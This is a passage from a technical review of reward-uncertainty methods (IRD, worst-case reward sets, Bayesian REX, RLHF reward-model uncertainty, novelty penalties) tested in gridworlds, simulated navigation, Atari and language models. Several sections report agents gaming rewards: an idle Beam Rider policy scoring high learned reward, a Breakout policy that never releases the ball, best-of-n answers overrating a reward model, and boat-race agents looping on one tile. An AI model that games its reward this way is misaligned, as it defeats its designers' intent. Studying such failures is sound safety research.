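That difference matters even though the MaxEnt-Z version of IRD already turns Alice's proxy into imaginary demonstrations. Someone who only demonstrates a route never writes down a weight for lava, so these experiments have no literal agent, and each group had to choose its own incautious robot for comparison. The experiments test only whether a robot is careful about what its teacher left out. They can't show whether it recovers from a misleading reward, such as one that relies on the wrong sensor, because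 nobody wrote a reward.

### The worst reward that fits an expert

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, used no probabilities at all. They gave their robot an expert's policy and had it consider every reward under which the expert was doing nearly as well as possible. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, this *consistent-reward set* is

$$P_R = \{\,w \in [-1,1]^k : w^\top\mu_E \ge w^\top\mu - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every policy}\,\}$$

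where $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ are the feature counts of the expert and of any other policy on the demonstration map. The counts are discounted, so each step matters 5% less than the one before. On the test map, the robot chooses the policy whose lowest total over this set is highest.

Huang and colleagues give an example with two routes and two possible rewards. The expert's route earns 100 under one reward and 70 under the other, while the alternative earns 90 under both. With a tolerance of 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert, who is at most 20 points short of the best. The robot therefore takes the alternative, which can't earn less than 90. With a tolerance of 15, it would rule out the second reward and copy the expert. The tolerance has a similar role to $\beta$ in IRD, but it either keeps a reward or rules it out entirely.

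In their gridworld, the expert worked on a 10×10 map with equal amounts of four terrains. The robot's map, which was 50×50 in the main illustration, also had a fifth terrain, coloured red, on 20% of its cells. Reaching the goal was worth 10, and in the published comparison the four familiar terrains were worth −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1 per cell.

Huang and colleagues computed the robot's policy by simulating a repeated game between the robot and an opponent. In each round, the robot chooses the best policy for the sum of the rewards picked so far, plus random noise. The opponent then picks the consistent reward that is worst for the robot's policies so far, also with noise. The average of the robot's policies approaches the worst-case optimum as the number of rounds grows. They ran 5,000 rounds and averaged the last 2,500 policies.

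Over 100 runs, the robot never crossed red terrain, and it divided its time among the other four types much as the expert had. This was a harder test than Lavaland, where lava covered only 5% of the map. If the red cells were scattered independently, a robot that ignored terrain would cross about 20 of them on the shortest route between opposite corners of a 50×50 map. But the researchers kept only maps on which the robot could reach the goal under every consistent reward, which may have removed the maps where worst-case planning would have left it stranded.

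The baseline robot knew the four familiar rewards exactly and used a random value between −1 and 0 for red. That value made red worse than any familiar terrain in about half of the runs and the best terrain on the map in about a tenth. A robot that took Alice's rewards literally, including the zero she left for red by mistake, would have preferred red every time, so the baseline was already more careful.

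A better comparison would have been a robot that used −1 for red, because the consistent-reward method does the same. No policy on the demonstration map can touch red, so the red weight drops out of every inequality in the set and can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the other weights are. On the test map, crossing red can only add to the red count, so the worst red weight is always −1. The expert taught the robot only about the four familiar terrains, so the robot avoided red because of the lower limit on the weights.

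Huang and colleagues call their approach arguably more robust than IRD because it assumes no distribution over rewards. But the limits of −1 and 1 are still an assumption, and they determine how bad unfamiliar terrain could be, as the width of the prior did for Rob. In the worst case, the penalty per cell for red was twice that for the worst familiar terrain. If the familiar rewards had ranged down to −1, the robot would have had no reason to treat red as worse than the worst terrain it knew.

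The robot in this experiment used one worst-case reward for everything it did, which corresponds to the per-route rule that did poorly in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed that rule's poor results to having too few samples. Huang and colleagues searched the whole set instead of sampling from it, and their robot avoided red completely. This result fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because the per-route and per-step rules rarely give different results when only one terrain is new.

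In another version, every move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The robot then kept further away from red. It still slipped onto red sometimes, but spent much less time there than the baseline. If all four directions are equally likely, each step beside a red cell has a 2.5% chance of ending on it. With a penalty of 1, that reduces the expected score by 0.025 points, a quarter of the smallest terrain penalty, so a short detour to stay away from red can be worthwhile.

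The method also made an agent avoid a zone that would have earned it points. In a standard control task, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced and earns one point per step. Huang and colleagues added a blue zone, where the agent lost 2 points per step, and a yellow zone, where it gained 2. One expert had practised with only the blue zone and another with only the yellow zone. An agent that learned from the first expert alone avoided both zones, so it missed the yellow one, which was this experiment's small version of the pot of gold. When the agent also learned from the second expert, whose demonstration came from a world with the yellow zone, it moved into that zone.

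### Pessimism that crosses the red

Planning for bad cases doesn't guarantee avoidance, even when the terrain is labelled. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) built a small grid of red and white cells with an exit in one corner. This time the demonstrator's map included red cells, but the demonstrator walked only on white, which suggested a dislike of red without showing how strong it was. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and looked for the policy with the highest average return over the worst 5% of cases, a measure called *conditional value at risk*.

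That policy took a shortcut through a red cell. Some of the sampled rewards penalised white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, so the long white route scored badly under them. Brown and colleagues then scored each policy by how much better it did than the demonstrator under the same reward. With this score, the most cautious policy avoided red completely.

Subtracting the demonstrator's total works like using the feature counts from training, the reference point that did best in Lavaland. If every cell carries a high penalty, the demonstrator's route does too, so the subtraction cancels most of the effect and leaves the difference between red and white. Huang and colleagues' robot avoided red without this correction, probably because its expert's choices left less doubt about the penalties for familiar terrains.

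Brown and colleagues regard full avoidance as the right goal only in some settings. They argue that a car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but that a new floor pattern poses much less risk to a robot vacuum cleaner. Their method therefore has a setting that mixes average return with return in the bad cases. As they gave the average more weight, the policy that had avoided red began to take the shortcut.

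### Mud in a simulated village

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), Ellis, Wigness and colleagues simulated a wheeled ground robot in a three-dimensional village with grass, asphalt, mud, buildings, trees and vehicles. A person drove the robot by remote control in an area without mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt. The robot then had to make three journeys in areas with mud.

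Ellis and colleagues compared two versions of their method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a single set of weights. One version started from a nearly uniform prior over the weights, and the other used a Dirichlet prior, which let the designer favour some terrains in advance. Each robot made every journey five times. The table gives the average share of time in mud and the average path length.

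| Journey | Uniform prior | Dirichlet prior | Maximum entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 20.9% in mud, length 335.8 | 6.2% in mud, length 343.4 | 31.2% in mud, length 327.0 |
| T2 | No mud, length 436.0 | No mud, length 431.0 | 17.2% in mud, length 267.2 |
| T3 | No mud, length 454.6 | No mud, length 492.6 | 89.9% in mud, length 465.0 |

On T2, the robot with the uniform prior drove 169 units (63%) further than the baseline to stay out of the mud. If the baseline drove at a steady speed, about 46 units of its route were muddy. On T3, the cautious robot's route was slightly shorter than the baseline's. The baseline had driven through mud there by preference rather than to save distance.

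The baseline made the same mistake as the literal agent in the story of Alice. Its weight for mud started at 0 and stayed there because the training area had no mud. Its weight for grass ended up at −0.304, so it preferred mud to grass.

The differences in mud between the Dirichlet robot and the baseline were statistically significant on all three journeys. But the five runs of each journey had the same start and goal, and varied only because the robot's mapping was imperfect. The tests therefore show that the robots behaved consistently on three journeys through one village, but can't show how often the method would work elsewhere.

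### Why did the robot avoid the mud?

Ellis and colleagues say their robots ranked mud last because they were so uncertain about it. Their published numbers point to a different reason.

The method assigns each terrain a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. After training, it measures how uncertain each weight is by its *entropy*, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all four values are equally likely. If the entropy is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the robot uses the lowest value, −2. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean. Ellis and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, so the threshold was 0.99.

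With the uniform prior, the entropy for mud was 0.981, just below the threshold, so the robot used the posterior mean, −0.687, instead of the worst case. The entropy for grass was 0.974, and its weight was also the posterior mean, −0.258. With the Dirichlet prior, the entropies were even lower. The robot therefore never used the worst case for any terrain, and its weights were the same as if it had ignored uncertainty and planned on the mean.

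The mean of −0.687 can be reconstructed from the prior. Training made the robot virtually certain that asphalt was worth 1. If it learned nothing about mud, the four values for mud would be equally likely and average −0.5. However, the prior rules out all three weights being equal, because such a reward would fit any demonstration. So if grass is also worth 1, mud must be −2, −1 or 0, which average −1. Giving grass a 37.4% chance of being worth 1 makes the mean for mud

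$$0.626 \times (-0.5) + 0.374 \times (-1) = -0.687$$

and its entropy 0.981. A single assumed probability thus reproduces both published figures, without any evidence about mud from training.

The ranking of mud below grass has a similar explanation. Given only that asphalt was worth 1, the means for grass and mud would both have been −0.6. Training raised the mean for grass to −0.258, even though the driver was trying to avoid grass, and left the mean for mud close to where it started. The robot kept off mud because of mud's low mean, which came from a prior weighted towards penalties. Asphalt was already at the top of the scale, so the robot's model ruled out the possibility that mud was better.

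A stricter setting wouldn't have isolated the effect of uncertainty either. Ellis and colleagues report that with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 (a threshold of 0.95), grass and mud would both get −2. The robot would have no preference between terrain it had seen in training and terrain it hadn't. Penalising mud alone would require a threshold above 0.974 and no higher than 0.981.

The Dirichlet prior gave mud a weight of −1.253, again without any mud in training. That lower weight probably explains much of the improvement on T1, where time in mud fell from 21% to 6%. The prior is a sensible way to use what a designer already knows about mud, but it requires the designer to have thought of mud.

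The robot's planner also used the simulator's own labels for the terrain in the camera images, so the robot never had to identify mud by its appearance. Each run began with a map made in advance.

### One tile with an unknown reward

The unknown-tile experiment by Bajgar and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that caution itself can change a route. The robot used the same posterior in both cases, but it crossed the tile when it planned on the mean and went around it when it planned on the mean minus two standard deviations.

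The result depends on how many standard deviations the planner subtracts. The mean value of crossing was only 2.8 points higher than that of going round. Subtracting two standard deviations lowered the value of crossing by 5.3 points, or about 2.65 per standard deviation. A robot that subtracted only one would probably still have crossed, and it would switch to going round at a little over one.

The tile's reward was also less uncertain than lava's was for Rob. The expert's map included the tile, so the expert's choice of route was evidence about its reward. Bajgar and colleagues discounted each step by 20%, so subtracting two standard deviations at the tile's original value of 10 each would have lowered the value of crossing by about 16 points. The drop of 5.3 suggests that the demonstration had already reduced the standard deviation to about 3. In Lavaland, the training map had no lava,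 so the proxy couldn't reduce Rob's uncertainty in this way.

Caution made much less difference when the researchers didn't design the map around it. Bajgar and colleagues also ran 100 random 8×8 grids, in which the expert's demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. They scored policies from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the best possible policy under the true reward. Using accurate posterior samples, they compared a planner that maximised expected return with one that maximised the average return over the worst 10% of cases. The cautious planner scored about 2 points higher in those worst cases and about 4 points lower in expected return. Under the true reward, the two scored almost the same, at 75.8 and 75.4.

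With the group's faster approximation to the posterior, the cautious planner gained less than 1 point in the bad cases and lost about 17 points of expected return. Both gains were smaller than the standard errors. Planning for rare bad cases relies on the tails of the posterior, and Bajgar and colleagues think their approximation captures the tails less well than the mean. In the same paper, they trained agents from the raw pixels of video games, but those experiments didn't include an unfamiliar hazard.

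### What the experimenters supplied

In all three experiments, the researchers made the new ground recognisable, limited how good or bad it could be, and chose how cautious the robot should be.

| Experiment | What marked the new ground | Possible rewards for it | Planning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | An indicator for the fifth terrain | Anything from −1 to 1 | Worst consistent reward |
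| Ellis and colleagues | The simulator's label for mud | −2, −1, 0 or 1 | Lowest value if entropy is at least 0.99, otherwise the mean |
| Bajgar and colleagues | A separate reward for each tile | Normal prior, mean −1, standard deviation 10 | Mean minus two standard deviations |

Small changes to these choices could have reversed the results. If Huang and colleagues had set the lowest possible red weight at −0.1, their robot would have had no reason to prefer even the best familiar terrain to red. If the mean for mud had been 0, Ellis and colleagues' robot would have preferred mud to grass, as the baseline did.

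Someone has to make choices like these for any robot that meets terrain its teacher never saw, and a designer who knows that mistakes could do serious harm can reasonably choose a pessimistic prior. The designer can do so without foreseeing the particular hazard, whereas labelling the hazard requires that foresight, or at least sensors that happen to distinguish it from other terrain. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a feature for the unknown terrain, and they suggest using non-linear models to extract features from raw sensor data.

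## Does the caution carry over to learned representations?

In the gridworld and village experiments, people chose the features or the simulator supplied them. A robot with a camera gets pixels, and a trained network, the *encoder*, turns them into the numbers its reward depends on. For Lavaland's caution to carry over, this robot would have to avoid a hazard that was absent from training and has no feature of its own, and do so because its reward samples disagree about the hazard. The reason matters because a robot can also avoid unfamiliar things for reasons unrelated to reward.

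Of the closest studies, some infer a distribution over rewards from learned features but don't plan cautiously with it, and others plan cautiously but use a measure of novelty that involves no reward samples.

### A linear reward on frozen features

The simplest way to keep Rob's mathematics is to train the encoder first, freeze it, and then infer only the weights of a linear reward on its outputs. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) did this for Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX. The encoder reduced each game state to 64 numbers. It learned partly from a ranking of 12 demonstrations and partly from tasks that required no reward, such as predicting the next state or the action that connected two states.

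Given reward weights $w$, the method assumes that someone ranks demonstration $j$ above demonstration $i$ with probability

$$P(j \succ i \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\, w^\top(\Phi_j-\Phi_i)\right)}$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the sum of the encoder's outputs over demonstration $i$. Evaluating this formula requires no planning. With 66 ranked pairs, Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 reward samples in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas a single sample from standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have taken over ten hours of training.

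A feature's weight drops out of this formula when the feature has the same total in every demonstration, as lava did in Lavaland. For their risk estimates, the researchers scaled each sample so that its squared weights added up to 1. The size of the encoder's outputs, a by-product of training, then determines how much doubt an unfamiliar feature can cause.

One experiment tested whether the posterior could be used to detect a policy that collects the learned reward without playing the game. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a policy that did nothing had a true score of 0 but survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. Its average learned reward across the posterior samples was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, so a planner using the mean would have chosen the idle policy. But the idle policy's 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5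 for the trained one.

The idle policy's 5th percentile is low largely because the policy ran for so long. Under a linear reward, a policy that produces the same features for twice as long has twice the spread in its total reward. The idle policy ran about 34 times as long as the best trained policy, and the gap between its mean and its 5th percentile was about 64 times as wide. Per step, the gap was about twice as wide.

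Demonstrations of equal length are a better test of whether bad behaviour increases uncertainty. In Enduro, a racing game, a person recorded one run of good driving and another in which they rammed as many cars as possible. The gap between the mean and the 5th percentile was 360 for good driving and 363 for ramming. Ramming still ranked lower under the posterior, but almost entirely because its mean was lower.

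In Breakout, where the player hits a ball to knock out layers of bricks, the 5th percentile gave misleading advice:

| Policy | Mean predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Optimised for the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

A planner using the 5th percentile would have picked the policy that scores 41 over the one that scores 401. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because the best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained little evidence about whether hitting the upper layers of bricks was good. This is the same problem as in the pot of gold example, except that here the features were learned rather than designed.

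Bayesian REX meets the part of the standard about disagreement between reward samples. However, its agents learned to play using the mean or the most probable reward, and the researchers used the 5th percentile only to compare finished policies. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) provides the missing planner, which trains policies to hedge against the less favourable rewards in a posterior. Its experiments cover continuous control tasks, and it leaves robust learning from raw pixels to future work.

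### The same algebra in language models

Developers of chatbots often train a *reward model* on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. A standard reward model outputs a single number with no measure of doubt. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to add one, including a Bayesian linear layer on the list of numbers $z$ that a language model computes for a prompt and response. The uncertainty about a response's reward is

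$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ describe the preferred and rejected response in each training pair. $H$ has the same form as Rob's posterior precision. The constant $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/s^2$, and differences between responses take the place of differences between routes. A feature that both responses share in every pair therefore keeps its full prior variance, like the lava indicator.

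In a trained network, though, few features are exactly constant. Suppose responses typically differ by 0.01 in some unusual direction, and $\lambda$ is 1. The weight in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.37 after 62,000 comparisons, about the size of one of the datasets, and 0.19 after 273,000, the size of the largest. The additional data about ordinary responses therefore roughly halves the uncertainty about unusual ones, much as a large $\beta$ would reduce Rob's uncertainty when he uses raw observations.

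van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, identify this as a general weakness of linear models with a fixed number of features. In their illustration, such a model has wide error bars in a gap between training points when it has 1,000 of them. With a million points, the error bars in the gap almost vanish, although the gap still contains no data.

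Reward models also have no fixed zero, so an ensemble of them can disagree widely about the overall level of reward while agreeing on every comparison. *RewardUQ* deals with this by pulling the ensemble's rewards towards zero during training. But it calculates the range of plausible preferences between two responses by combining the highest plausible reward for one with the lowest for the other. Any uncertainty the two rewards share therefore counts twice, as it did for the two lava cells under Lavaland's per-step rule, when it should cancel.

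The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings, but it did much better when its encoder was a language model already tuned to judge responses than when it was a generic one. With a generic model, methods that also adjusted the encoder did better. These scores combine accuracy with justified confidence on a fixed set of comparisons, and *RewardUQ* doesn't train a chatbot against the uncertain rewards. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does use a similar posterior, over about 512 weights on a frozen language model, but to choose which questions to ask people.

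Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out how a chatbot could use such a posterior cautiously. They replace a response's uncertain reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r = -\tau\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

(They write $\beta$ for $\tau$, but this $\beta$ is unrelated to Alice's skill at writing rewards.) A very large $\tau$ gives the mean, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the result approaches the lowest reward among the samples. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\tau)$, a variance penalty like the one Liampas tested. Lava whose reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would get −2.5 when $\tau$ is 0.2, about the same as the worst of 100 samples.

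If $\sigma$ is 0, the formula gives the mean for any value of $\tau$. Hahami and colleagues therefore warn that this kind of pessimism is only as informative as the posterior it uses. With a frozen encoder, the posterior cannot represent uncertainty about a difference that the encoder has removed.

### When the encoder makes new things look familiar

*Feature collapse* occurs when an encoder gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one. Lava labelled "dirt" in the classifier condition is an extreme example.

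Partial collapse can remove Rob's caution. Suppose lava looks like dirt except that it glows, and the encoder reduces the glow to a feature with a value of 0.01. If Rob knows that dirt is worth −0.1 and his prior for the glow weight has a standard deviation of 1, a lava cell would be worth about −0.125 under the worst of 100 samples. In the earlier choice between a lava shortcut and a dirt detour, Rob took the detour only if lava was worth less than −0.4 under at least one sample. Here he would cross the lava, even though his camera clearly picked up the glow.

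van Amersfoort and colleagues studied networks that feed an encoder's outputs into a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training data. They show that the usual training objective encourages collapse. Once the model fits the data, what remains of the objective is mainly a penalty for complexity, and the encoder can reduce it by placing the features of different training points along the same line. In a two-dimensional demonstration with two clusters of points, an unconstrained encoder squashed the whole plane onto a line. One point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

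The researchers also measured the effect on photographs. They trained networks to classify animals and vehicles, then checked whether the networks were more uncertain about pictures of house numbers. The score was the chance that a network was more uncertain about a random house number than about a random familiar photograph, so guessing would score 0.5. One method scored 0.498 with an unconstrained encoder and 0.959 with a constrained one. This problem did not show up in the unconstrained network's accuracy, which was still 93.6% on familiar photographs.

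The constraint requires distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$a\,\|x-x'\| \le \|f(x)-f(x')\| \le b\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from producing huge changes in the features. The researchers enforce both limits approximately, by restricting how far each layer can stretch its input and by adding connections that carry the input past each layer. The constrained and unconstrained encoders also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. A second method improved less, from 0.876 to 0.958.

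An encoder that preserves distances would let Rob notice the lava's glow, but it would let him notice fallen leaves and shadows just as well. If his prior gave every direction the same width, he would become wary of those too. An encoder trained to pick out what matters for reward could avoid this, but Alice would have to train it on examples in which glowing ground mattered.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that even a carefully tuned detector will make some errors if it measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training, because an unfamiliar input can have typical features and a familiar one can have odd features. Only a few feature dimensions help with detection, and a model usually can't tell which ones without examples of unfamiliar inputs, which Alice doesn't have.

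### A posterior inside the network

Freezing the encoder keeps the algebra simple, but the reward evidence can then no longer improve the features. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by training a network to output the posterior itself. It estimates *Q-values*: $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. They recover the reward by subtracting the value of what comes next:

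$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, while computing Q-values from rewards requires solving a planning problem. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. State-action pairs with similar embeddings get strongly correlated Q-values. The maximum in the formula isn't normally distributed, so Bajgar and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution, which gives them a normal posterior for the reward as well.

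Training balances two aims, making the expert's actions probable under the Q-values and keeping the resulting rewards close to a prior. Where the expert's actions reveal little, the second aim should keep the uncertainty near its prior level. In a small gridworld, the researchers can enforce closeness to the prior in every cell. On 100 random grids, the network's 90% intervals contained the true reward of 90% of the states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier method that also trains a network to output a reward posterior.

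With continuous states or images, they can compare the posterior with the prior only at a sample of states. They warn that the posterior "is trained only where data are provided" and recommend adding states that the expert didn't visit, such as those from the robot's own practice runs. Alice could do this on her training map, but no practice run there would reach lava, so nothing in training would keep the network's uncertainty about lava near the prior. Its output for lava would depend on how it extrapolated. Rob's linear posterior, by contrast, stays as uncertain as the prior about a lava indicator even when training includes no lava.

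AVRIL's uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong even in familiar states. On a 3×3 grid, its standard deviation for the reward was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where accurate sampling gave standard deviations between 40 and 64. Raising one setting from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all the remaining uncertainty, and lowering it to 0.1 returned the posterior almost to the prior.

Planning for the worst tenth of cases helped most where the posterior was poor. On the 100 random grids, it raised AVRIL's true score from −22.2, which is worse than a random policy, to 36.7. With the new method's better posterior, the same planning lowered the true score from 70.8 to 66.9. Caution may therefore help protect against a bad posterior, although a better posterior raised the score far more.

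For the tests from raw pixels, Bajgar and colleagues trained the whole network, including its encoder, on 20 expert games each of Pong and Space Invaders. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that produces only a single estimate. The new method also predicted the expert's moves in unseen games much better than IQ-Learn did. Learning a posterior therefore lowered performance only slightly, as the researchers had set out to show. They didn't report a cautious policy for either game or introduce anything the training games lacked.

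The prior for these games also took a lot of manual design. It correlates the rewards of two screens according to how similar they are in small patches, motion, coarse layout and individual pixels. For Pong, patches and motion have weights of 0.45 each. These weights determine which screens count as similar, much as the choice of features did for Rob. The standard preparation for Atari games converts each screen to shades of grey, so if lava and grass were equally bright, the difference between them would be lost before the image reached the encoder.

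*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) links uncertainty more closely to behaviour. It trains a language reward model to output a distribution of rewards for each response, and it lowers the reward during the chatbot's training when that distribution indicates uncertainty. The model detected unfamiliar samples better than earlier uncertainty-aware reward models. This comes close to the standard, but the trained network predicts its uncertainty, whereas Rob's comes from comparing reward functions that fit the same evidence.

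### Measuring novelty without a reward posterior

A separate novelty detector avoids the need to infer a distribution over rewards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested such a detector on language models that generate many answers to a question and submit the one with the highest reward-model score. As the number of answers grows, the reward model is more likely to overrate the highest-scoring one.

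Their method adapts *random network distillation*, which researchers developed to make agents explore. A small network, the predictor, learns to copy the outputs of a fixed network on familiar inputs. Where it copies badly, the input is probably new. An exploring agent gets a bonus for such inputs, but Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty:

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

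Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $T$ is one of the reward model's internal layers, and $P$ is the predictor. The researchers trained the predictor on typical answers to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They then tested the method on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500 problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each table entry gives the best accuracy for any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512 answers.

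| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with novelty penalty | Novelty penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best, which is closer to imitation than to cautious pursuit of a reward.

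In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it down to 996th, and a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. Unlike the short answer, the long one lacked the required format for the final number, and Yu and colleagues think this probably made it look unfamiliar to the detector. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

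The best accuracy with 512 answers was 74.9% when the predictor copied a random network, compared with 81.0% when it copied the reward model's features. A full-sized predictor had about half the copying error of a lightweight one, but its accuracy with 512 answers was lower, at 80.2% instead of 82.2%. The researchers' explanation is that a predictor can become good enough to copy the features of unfamiliar answers too, and then it no longer detects them.

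Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified linear setting. They assume that the true reward depends only on familiar directions in the feature space, while the reward model can be wrong about all the others. In Lavaland, this would mean that the true weight on lava was 0 and the proxy wrongly gave it some other value. Penalising novelty then can't sacrifice any true reward, because nothing new is really good or bad. The proof shows why the penalty protects against errors in the reward model, but it doesn't cover cases where something new is really harmful, like lava, or really valuable, like gold.

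Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, used a novelty penalty to plan the movements of a simulated robot arm. A frozen image network called DINOv2 turns camera images into features, and a world model predicts how each action will change those features. The researchers trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same images as the world model. It reconstructs unfamiliar features poorly, so they used its reconstruction error as the penalty. The planner looks for actions that minimize this error, added up over the predicted steps, plus the distance between the predicted final state and a picture of the goal.

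The penalty reduced the final distance between the objects and their goal positions by 7% when the arm pushed small particles, 27% for a rope and 42% for a cloth, compared with the same system without the penalty. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, with the best of four penalty weights for that task. With a weight of 0.25, the reduction for the rope was only 18%, and with 0.125 the particles ended up further from the goal than with no penalty.

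This penalty guards against a mistake that Rob's reward posterior can't address, such as planning to walk normally across grass that has become slippery. If the slippery patch looked different, the autoencoder could penalise the plan more heavily even though every reward sample assigned grass the same reward. The robot arm's goal is fixed, so its planner doesn't model any uncertainty about what the designer wants. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method favours reliability over states the robot hasn't seen.

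A detector can also pick up differences that a reward posterior misses, because it doesn't have to rely on the same features. Yu and colleagues' predictor starts from the text of the answer, so its error can be large even where the reward model's features have collapsed. But a detector doesn't measure whether a difference matters, so it could give the same penalty to lava and to the shaded dirt that Rob crossed confidently under his linear reward.

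The two approaches also differ in what they learn from a person's judgement. After the Breakout experiment, Brown and colleagues added one game by the high-scoring policy, ranked above the original demonstrations, and one by the idle policy, ranked below them. The high-scoring policy's 5th percentile rose from −370 to 289, and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. Training a novelty detector on the same two games would reduce the penalty on both policies by making them look more familiar, because a detector learns what has happened before, not which outcome the person preferred.

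## Would the method pass richer safety gridworlds?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Lavaland to demonstrate IRD, so it suits the method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), published the same year, provides tests that are less favorable to IRD. It contains nine small environments that show how a reinforcement learning agent can go wrong. Each grid is at most 10×10, and a run lasts up to 100 steps. Typically, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal.

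Each environment gives the agent a visible reward and has a hidden *performance function* that measures what the experimenters actually want. In five environments the two differ, and Leike and colleagues call these specification problems. In the other four, the robustness problems, the two are identical and the difficulty lies in earning the reward. The visible reward resembles Alice's proxy and the performance function resembles her true reward, so the suite seems well suited to IRD.

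Leike and colleagues mention IRD as a promising approach to side effects, but they trained only A2C and Rainbow, two neural-network agents that learn by trial and error to maximise the visible reward. A brief literature search found no run of IRD on any of the nine environments, and the follow-ups by Mindermann and colleagues and by Liampas used their own tasks. For now, we have to judge how IRD would do by applying its formula to the rules of each environment.

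### A bridge that moves by one cell

The suite's lava world sounds like Lavaland but poses a different problem. The agent trains on a map where a bridge crosses a lake of lava, and is tested on a map where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The visible reward is correct and already penalises lava.

Since some routes on the training map cross lava and others don't, Rob can learn from the proxy that Alice wants him to stay out of it. His samples might differ on how bad lava is, as they did for the marsh, but few would make it attractive. He would find the bridge on the new map and cross it. The literal agent from Lavaland would do the same, because it also plans on the new map and its reward is right, so Rob gains nothing here by doubting the reward.

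A2C and Rainbow failed this test for another reason. They had learned which moves worked on one map, and they didn't work out a new route when the map changed. After a million training steps, they averaged −78.5 and −72.5 on the test map. In some runs the agent went straight into the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent could sense the lava as it moves, or it could choose a route that stays as far from the lava as possible. The second remedy is caution about where the lava is. IRD's posterior represents uncertainty only about lava's reward, so it gives Rob no reason to keep away from the edge.

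### Rewards that already fail in training

In the boat race environment, the agent should sail clockwise round a small track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. It can also step back off an arrow and enter it again, which earns 3 points every second step. This nets 50 points in 100 steps, the same as sailing laps. A2C and Rainbow both learned to go back and forth.

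IRD assumes that Alice's proxy produces behaviour she likes in the training environment. That assumption is false here, so the inference would go wrong. Suppose Alice values each step of net clockwise progress at 0.1, which makes a run of laps worth 10 points more to her than a run spent on one arrow. If she could have written a reward that produced laps, with $\beta = 1$ she would have been about 22,000 times as likely to write it as the proxy she chose. Because she didn't write it, Rob would conclude that she doesn't care about progress.

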